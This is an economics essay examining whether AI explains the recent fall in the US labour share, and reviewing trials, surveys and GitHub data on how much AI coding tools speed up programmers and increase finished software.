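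In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger suspect that rising market power reduced labour's share. They estimate that in 1980 US firms charged 21% more than the cost of producing one more unit, and that in 2016 they charged 61% more. If all of that increase had reduced payments to labour and capital in equal proportion, labour's share would have fallen by a quarter, from its 1980s average of 62.4% to about 47%, which is lower than it has ever been. Part of the higher margin must therefore have paid for overheads, including the salaries of managers and marketing staff. In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), James Traina found that most of the increase disappeared when he counted such overheads as costs of production.

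Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that employers share less of their economic rents with workers than they used to, because unions are weaker and shareholders more demanding. On this view, profits can rise even if firms have no more power over their customers than before. The timing of the unions' decline fits this explanation poorly, though. Union membership among private-sector employees fell from about 17% in 1983 to 9% in 2000 and 6% in 2024, so most of the loss came before labour's share began its long fall.

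The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, dates the shift against labour to around 1980. McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, cites its estimate that productivity has risen more than 90% since then and hourly pay only 33%. But the size of such gaps depends partly on the choice of workers and price index, and labour's share was still above 61% in the 1990s.

The parts of the fall that these studies attribute to accounting, trade and cheaper equipment add up to more than twice the total fall. The studies cover different periods and use different measures, so the sum isn't a fair test of any one of them, but they can't all be right about the same decline. Some of the causes probably also act partly through others. Cheap computers may have helped large retailers outgrow small ones, and threatening to move a factory abroad weakens its union.

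### Does the timing fit AI?

Most of the fall in labour's share came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Employees' pay fell by 7 percentage points as a share of gross domestic income between 2000 and late 2026, and 4.9 of those points had been lost by 2022, when the share was 51.7%. It fell by only 0.3 points over the next two years, as millions of people started using tools like ChatGPT. Only the later fall, of 1.8 points between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, looks at all like an effect of AI.

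If firms were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, and saving money by it, output per hour should have grown faster as labour's share fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data for businesses outside farming show the reverse:

| Period | Output per hour | Hourly pay | Price of output | Approximate change in labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 2.4% | −0.5% |
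| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% | −1.7% |

(The last column is hourly pay growth minus the growth of productivity and prices, as a percentage of the share's own level.)

Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when labour's share was nearly flat. By 2026 productivity was growing slightly more slowly than its average since 1947. The change was in the prices firms charged, which rose faster than pay, at an annual rate of 7.0% in the second quarter.

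So-so automation, which displaces workers without saving much, could lower labour's share without a jump in productivity. If so, it should also hold down pay. Pay adjusted for consumer prices did grow more slowly, by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter compared with 2.2% in 2024. But pay in dollars grew faster than in 2025, so higher inflation is enough to explain the difference between those two years.

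Oil is one likely reason for the higher prices. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, describes a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. When oil prices jump, producers earn more without hiring anyone, which lowers labour's share. High prices for scarce AI hardware would have the same effect. The table is therefore evidence against large savings from using AI, but it doesn't show that the AI boom is irrelevant.

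Research on the years since the pandemic also suggests a cause older than AI. In June 2026 economists at the New York Fed found that labour's share had fallen much as it did after earlier recessions, and because of the same forces within industries. Scheid quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who agrees that the pattern resembles the past but doubts that labour's share will recover. The comparison also predates most of the 2026 fall.

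The return on capital in US companies outside finance was higher after the pandemic than before, and still high in early 2026, according to a note by JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli that Phillips quotes. Either automation or market power could explain the rise, but it started too early for generative AI to have caused it.

### Selling AI and saving money with it

A company can profit from AI by selling chips, computing power or models, or by using them to produce the same output with fewer people. Both lower labour's share, although only the second is automation.

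Suppose a US chip designer sells chips for $1,000. It pays a foreign factory $300 to make them and its own staff $100 to design them. Its value added is $700, of which labour gets 14%. Every such sale lowers the national labour share, even if no customer uses the chips to replace a worker.

An investment boom also makes total profits look higher for a while. When a company buys $1,000 of chips, it deducts the cost from its profit over several years, but the seller counts its profit straight away. If the spending stopped, the sellers would stop earning these profits, but the buyers would still have years of depreciation to deduct.

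Baker's industry breakdown for 2019 to the second quarter of 2026 is the best available evidence on who earned the extra profits. The economy grew 53.5% in current dollars over that period.

| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals (largely drugs) | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 110.6% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |

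Profits in the industry that makes computers and chips grew among the fastest, as one would expect if selling AI equipment were very profitable. Much of the information industry also sells AI, though that industry includes publishing and broadcasting, and some of its firms are heavy users of AI. But profits grew faster in fossil fuels than in either industry, and about as fast in drug making, and neither fossil fuels nor drug making depends on an AI boom. Baker describes the rise in profits as "pretty much across the board" and attributes it to concentration, weaker unions, longer patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes.

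These percentages don't show how many dollars each industry added to total profits. An industry with small profits in 2019 could quadruple them and still add less than retail did by doubling its own. The statistics also tend to assign a company's whole profit to its main business, so a retailer that runs a large cloud-computing service may make retailing look more profitable than it is. Because the breakdown starts in 2019, it can't separate the effects of the AI boom from those of the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

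Much of the money spent on AI equipment doesn't become US income. Net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Roytburg's article. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing, on net, to gross domestic product. The income that stays in the US comes from designing chips, building data centres and selling computing power. Construction workers get some of it, but chip design and cloud computing employ few people relative to their revenue.

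Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the low labour share largely predate the AI boom. According to Roytburg, Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and firms hiring less after overhiring in the pandemic, and says AI has so far only added to concentration. Daco expects large firms to gain first, as they did from railways and the internet. In the 1990s the productivity gains then spread through the economy and wages followed, but Roytburg sees no guarantee that the gains from AI will spread on the same timetable. Daco thinks labour's share could fall even below 50% as long as the gains stay concentrated.

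James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, takes the opposite view. He told Scheid that AI has already raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring. Long puts more weight on investment, arguing that companies are spending heavily on AI and data storage and that the returns go largely to shareholders.

Long's argument is mostly about who owns and sells AI, so it is compatible with Daco's. Knightley's is harder to reconcile with the data. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.3% while hours worked rose only 0.2%, which looks like growth without hiring, but in 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it, output rose 3.2% and hours didn't rise at all. Some firms may well have cut jobs because of AI, but if so, the effect is still too small to stand out in national figures. Profits from selling AI, by contrast, have probably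 contributed to the recent fall in labour's share, though nobody has measured the amount well.

### Other rich countries

Firms in Europe and Japan can use most of the same AI models as American firms, so if replacing workers with AI were lowering labour's share, the share should eventually fall there too. The earlier decline was less widespread than Karabarbounis and Neiman's title suggests. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) noted that many countries' corporate accounts include self-employed people and housing, which the US accounts mostly leave out. After correcting for this, they found that labour's share fell in the United States but stayed fairly stable in most other large rich economies.

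Autor and Kausik's data also show a slight rise in labour's share since 1995 across ten European countries and Japan. This counts against cheaper computers as the main cause of the American fall, because every rich country could buy them. It fits better with a cause specific to the United States, such as weaker competition, or with American firms having used the technology differently.

The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook: May 2025 Update* puts labour's share of world income at 52.4% in 2024, down from 53.0% in 2014, with the largest falls in Africa and the Americas. In the United States, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income fell by 0.8 percentage points over the same decade. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the organization also counts part of what the self-employed earn as labour income.

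These figures stop just before the steep US fall of 2025 and 2026. Many of the largest sellers of AI chips and cloud computing are American, so profits from selling AI should lower labour's share in the United States first. If labour's share holds steady in Europe and Japan while firms there adopt AI at a similar pace, those profits will be a more likely explanation for the US fall than AI replacing workers. If the share falls there too and productivity rises, replacement will be more plausible.

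## How much faster do programmers work with generative AI?

Programmers are probably faster with current AI tools than without them, but nobody has measured the difference well. In the best-known trials, which tested older tools, the change in time per task ranged from a 56% decrease to a 19% increase. The amount of time saved matters for pay as well as output, since it determined how far wages eventually rose in the furniture example.

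The percentages below are changes in time per task, which differ from changes in speed, unless otherwise stated. A programmer who finishes a one-hour task in 30 minutes uses 50% less time but produces 100% more per hour.

### Tools that complete code

GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used AI tool for programmers, suggested the next few lines of code as they typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked freelance developers to write an HTTP server, a basic program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

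GitHub's own researchers measured this result in 95 people doing one two-hour exercise, writing a basic HTTP server. It nevertheless became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learned from. They also cite a company trial by Paradis and colleagues (2024), again with a set task, in which the time saving was only 21%.

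*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines trials during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Each company gave Copilot to a random group before everyone else. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval is about 6% to 46%. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21% less time per task, a much smaller saving than in the HTTP exercise. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because a working week includes meetings and other duties that code completion cannot shorten.

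MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran these trials and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A bigger weakness is that the trials measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that a colleague reviews. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. Random assignment does not remove this problem if Copilot itself changes how people divide their work.

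### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both the artificial task and the flexible count. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

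Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were defined before the flip, splitting up the work afterwards could not change the result. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

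Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read the design in advance predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues' estimate of a 19% slowdown accounts for how hard developers expected each task to be. Before this adjustment, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but developers had also forecast that those tasks would be slightly harder.

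Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Waiting for the model took only 4% of their time, so a faster model with the same error rate would not have saved much time.

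Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten rules that were unavailable to the models. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best. These comparisons are speculative, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, because only 16 developers took part.

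The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This weakens the common objection that the developers slowed down because they were new to the tools, though the trial can't rule out that hundreds of hours of practice would have helped.

The gap between felt and measured speed is harder to explain. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker. But people can also underestimate the time saved. In the HTTP exercise, participants guessed that Copilot had saved them about 35% of their time, when it had saved 56%. Self-reports therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much time AI saves.

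Even a well-run trial covers only one setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what a repeat might find if results varied between settings as much as they do in a sample of economics trials. With the same generation of tools, programmers in the repeat could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 times as fast to 2.8 times as slow, and there would be about a 72% chance that the average effect was a slowdown. Most of that range comes from the assumed variation, because a single trial can't show how other trials would differ. The estimate is still a reason not to apply the 19% figure to programmers in general.

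### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents were spreading. These are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

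For the returning developers, the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% quicker in less than a year, but six of the original 16 did not come back, and both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026 but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for how much (METR, 2026).

The main problem is that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to include. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to spend time working without AI.

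To see how this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three.

| Tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 14 | 12.6 | 10% |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| All ten | 20 | 13.8 | 31% |

If the developer holds back the three tasks that suit AI, the trial covers only the other seven and measures a saving of 10%. The coin flip still gives the right answer for those seven tasks, but the developer's saving across all ten is 31%. If a colleague who saves 50% on every task refuses to take part, the trial misses that saving too.

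Unfinished tasks add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on tasks that were going badly, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Time also became difficult to record. A developer who spends an hour switching between two agents on separate tasks may log the full hour for each task, which records two hours for one hour of work. METR judged this problem less severe overall than the missing tasks, but considers the recorded times unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

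The missing tasks bias the estimate downward only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on average. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all tasks, by 12% where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% elsewhere. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the difference.

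TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving to 20%. The true figure could be higher still, because no adjustment can show how much time AI would have saved on a 20-hour task that nobody submitted.

### Coding agents in 2026

No published trial has randomly assigned experienced programmers to do a broad range of their ordinary work with and without the latest agents. The problems that spoiled METR's second trial now make such a trial hard to run. Researchers have instead set fixed tasks, compared one model with another, or asked people what they think.

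METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. But it suggests that estimates of these savings go out of date quickly. Someone who gained nothing from Opus 4.6 would still save 45% of their time with Fable 5, if the result carried over to their work.

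AI seems well suited to building a screen from a finished design. In *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026), developers built two detailed interfaces and took between 47% and 69% less time with AI than by hand. For one of the technologies tested, the average time fell from almost nine hours to under three. AI also narrowed the gap between fast and slow developers, and the interfaces built with it were more complete.

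According to *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an AI agent did not help robotics engineers finish more tasks, finish sooner or produce better solutions over two test days in industry. It helped only with a highly repetitive piece of code that they already knew exactly how to specify. The engineers had little experience with agents, and by the second day the code they wrote with AI was closer in quality and readability to the code they wrote without it, so lack of practice may explain part of the disappointing result.

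Working faster can also leave programmers with a poorer understanding of their code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by now, and a newer one might have handled more of the work. Poor understanding causes problems later, when somebody has to repair the program, so a trial that stops measuring at completion will miss them.

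### What programmers report

Surveys give the largest figures. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said they did tasks three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording.

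Gains in speed and value differ because people take on new tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours a week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and one hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 59 hours, so she seems to be almost 1.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of her usual work, she has produced no more value than she would have without AI. For this reason, METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

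Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers were in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, put the gain at 1.3 times, but METR's trial from that spring measured a slowdown, though with different people.

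Records of actual work don't rely on memory, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast in January 2026 on tasks where they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats this as a soft upper bound. People tend to give an agent the tasks it does well, so they would gain less on the rest of their work.

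The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. No one could do that much in a day without AI, so if the estimates are even roughly right, some engineers were far more productive with AI on some days. Epoch regards its figures as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

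### Two very large rewrites

The most striking results in 2026 came from translating whole programs into another programming language. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines, so the rate was almost 49,000 lines a day.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer directed most of the work with a team's support and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. He also estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

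The rewrite would have cost $1 million if it had taken five engineers a year, at $200,000 each. One engineer for three and a half months plus the AI bill comes to about $180,000, excluding the supporting team's time. Automation that saved this much would not be "so-so" in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense.

These cases show what is possible, but they can't establish the average time saved, because people write about the rewrites that worked. Suppose 100 teams attempt a rewrite with AI, and ten finish in a tenth of the usual time while the other 90 save nothing. The average saving is 9%, but anyone who reads only about the ten successes will conclude that it is 90%.

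Translation also suits AI unusually well. The old program defines what the new one must do, so an agent can run both, compare the results and correct its own mistakes. A request for a new feature rarely comes with such a precise definition. Many of these rewrites would never have happened without AI because they would have cost too much. If a company would otherwise have kept its old program, its gain is the value of the new version, which may be much less than the value of a team's year of work.

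### Why the results differ

Converting the main trials to the same units makes them easier to compare. The last column is the one that corresponds to labour productivity.

| Trial | Main tools | Time per task | 95% interval | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one set exercise | Code completion | −56% | −89% to −21% | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | Code completion | about −21% | about −32% to −6% | +26% |
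| METR, early 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| METR, later trial, returning developers | Agents of late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| METR, later trial, new recruits | Agents of late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

(The figures for Cui and colleagues assume that developers with and without Copilot worked the same hours.)

The time saved seems to depend more on the type of task than on how new the tool is, since the oldest tool produced the biggest saving. AI saves the most time when the work starts from nothing or has an exact specification, as with the HTTP server, the two interfaces and the Bun rewrite, and the least when the work depends on knowledge nobody has written down. On similar tasks, better models appear to help, based on METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

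Experience also matters, but it is hard to separate from familiarity with the code. In the company trials, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, and in the web-game study, novices with an agent wrote code as accurate as that of stronger students. The developers in METR's first trial were both skilled programmers and experts on their particular projects, so either could explain their slowdown. Becker and colleagues expected larger time savings on small, new projects. METR's second trial included more of these, but the new recruits who brought them saved less time than the returning developers. This is weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, since the intervals overlap and the missing tasks could have distorted either figure.

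The answer can depend as much on the measure as on the tool. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research on AI coding assistants. A typical study uses five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple claim that holds in every context. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, cited by Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, found a moderate positive effect on average, about a third of the usual spread between participants.

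Counts of pull requests can mislead badly without a comparison group. Li and colleagues followed vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, where the number of accepted pull requests rose from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. But the project was new in 2023, and the number of contributors grew by about ten every month, to an average of 274, or roughly three pull requests per contributor a month. The growth in the total is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helped any of them.

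Lines of code are an even worse measure of output, because AI tends to write more of them for the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what this might mean for their total output. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding, that AI helped with nothing else, and that code and other work combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, near the middle of that range, gives about 4.4 times as much useful code and 2.1 times the output.

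Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. He also assumes that people spend their time where it is most valuable, which is doubtful because building things with an agent is fun. More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that slower code review absorbs part of the gain from agents.

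## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Programmers who adopt AI tools finish more software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. In the main study of this question, three generations of tools together raised the number of saved code changes by about 180%, but the number of published versions of programs by only about 30%. Published versions are closer to what economists mean by output, because unused code has little economic value.

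### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A developer saves related edits as a commit and groups commits into a pull request. Approved changes join the project, and its owners periodically publish a release, a numbered version for people to use.

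The study covers autocomplete tools like the early Copilot and two kinds of coding agent. Interactive agents write and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone, then submit a pull request. Demirer and colleagues identified adopters from Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use and from traces that agents leave in public code.

Adoption was not random, and people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with an active developer who had made a similar number of commits and had not visibly adopted any tool. They took the partner's figures from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They measured a tool's effect as the adopter's percentage change in weekly output minus the partner's, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

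| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% | +4% |
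| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +31% | +12% |

The paper's headline figures for commits (40%, 140% and 180%) are cumulative across the three generations, as are its figures for projects (50%) and releases (30%). Its conclusion compares 741% more lines of code with 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases, but those figures are for interactive agents alone.

Adding up the figures for each generation of tools gives only a rough total, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they have no release figure of their own, though any releases they helped with would mostly be counted in the 20%.

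Each figure is also an average of individual percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average more than a professional who goes from 20 to 30. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting each group by its earlier output lowers the average gain from 109% to about 70%.

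### The same pattern without AI

The last column of the table is a check on the method, using Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker may make programmers more productive, but it contains no AI. Interactive agents score well above it on every measure except releases, where they lead by only 8 percentage points. Autocomplete scores above it on only three of the six measures.

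Docker isn't a perfect benchmark, because these people adopted it in 2025, when many were probably also using AI. But the comparison suggests that part of the measured gain comes from people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. It also shows that a large gain in lines of code can come with a smaller gain in releases even when the new tool isn't an AI tool.

The release figures also cover only about 12% of the agent adopters. Because the study measures percentage changes, it drops anyone whose projects had no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, including everyone who used an agent to publish a first program. The average also combines very different results for different products: 29% more releases for people who adopted Claude Code, 38% more for GitHub's autonomous agent and no increase for OpenAI's Codex.

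Demirer and colleagues count how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, not how much each release contained. A project that publishes every month will probably keep doing so even if each version has twice as many new features, and one contributor out of twenty can hardly change its schedule. Growth in finished software could therefore be larger than 20%, even if busy periods inflate the figure.

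An earlier estimate of the increase in commits is far lower. For *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti et al. trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (small self-contained blocks of code) and applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Comparing the same developers over time, they found that going from no AI code to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits.

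The *Science* figure is a tenth of the 36% that Demirer and colleagues estimate for autocomplete. Daniotti et al. acknowledge that mistakes in recognising AI code lower the *Science* estimate, and busy periods probably raise Demirer and colleagues' estimate. The true effect of the early tools on commits probably lies between the two. Neither figure provides much evidence about agents, which spread after the *Science* data end.

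Daniotti et al. also found that the whole gain went to experienced developers, whose commits rose 6.2%. Newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, a larger share than experienced developers, but had no measurable gain. In the company trials of Copilot, less experienced developers gained more, so it is still unclear who benefits most.

Daniotti et al. estimate that AI produced an extra $23 billion to $38 billion worth of code a year, based on US spending of $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on coding work. The estimate assumes that an additional commit is worth as much as an existing one, which is doubtful if releases grow more slowly than commits.

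### More apps, but little more use

Demirer and colleagues also collected monthly data from four software marketplaces, because a count of releases doesn't show whether anyone uses them. They measured use by the ratings or downloads that new apps received in their first three months.

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, spring 2026 | Total use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
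| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | roughly flat |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before |
| SourceForge | a few hundred | no acceleration | – |

More recent figures look similar. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, double the number a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose just 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

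Most new apps get almost no users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not helped people find software that suits them better.

That conclusion is too strong, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be a larger number. If monthly iPhone releases doubled from 45,000 to 90,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with some audience would rise from 9,450 to 12,600. People might also be switching to apps they like better without downloading more apps overall.

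New apps may go unnoticed whatever their quality, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones and search rankings can feature only so many apps. A flat total therefore doesn't prove that the new apps are bad. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether poor quality or a shortage of attention explains the flat total, and they had barely a year of data from after agents appeared.

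App stores also omit much of the software that businesses pay for, such as internal systems and improvements to existing products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers customers who use agents to write their own programs. If a shop owner has an agent build a stock-keeping tool, the finished software never appears in a marketplace. If she cancels a subscription as a result, measured software sales fall.

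### Why ten times the code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, which are necessary steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new work, such as reviewing that output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which they describe as the elasticity between AI and human effort. At that value, extra code does very little to make up for missing review.

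Suppose a team finishes 100 features a year, and writing code and reviewing it have equal weight. AI then multiplies the amount of code by g while people review for the same number of hours as before. With an elasticity of 0.25, the constant-elasticity function gives:

features = 100 × [0.5 × g^m + 0.5]^(1/m), where m = (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3

If g is 10, then g^m is 0.001, the bracket is 0.5005, and the team finishes 126 features. With unlimited code, the bracket falls only to 0.5, and the team still finishes 126. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling of code.

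| Amount of code | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | +21% | +33% | +41% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +82% | +216% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +100% | no limit |

More review raises the limit on how many features the team can finish. With ten times the code and twice the review, it finishes about 251 features instead of 126. AI could do that review, and if it could also test the program and decide which features were worth building, no human step would limit how much the team finished.

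People could also do more reviewing. If they used to spend half their hours writing code and AI now does all of that, they can double the time they spend reviewing. The calculation that gives 26% assumes they don't. Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at the later stages fixed, which they call a significant simplification. Their elasticity therefore describes what happens before a team reorganises.

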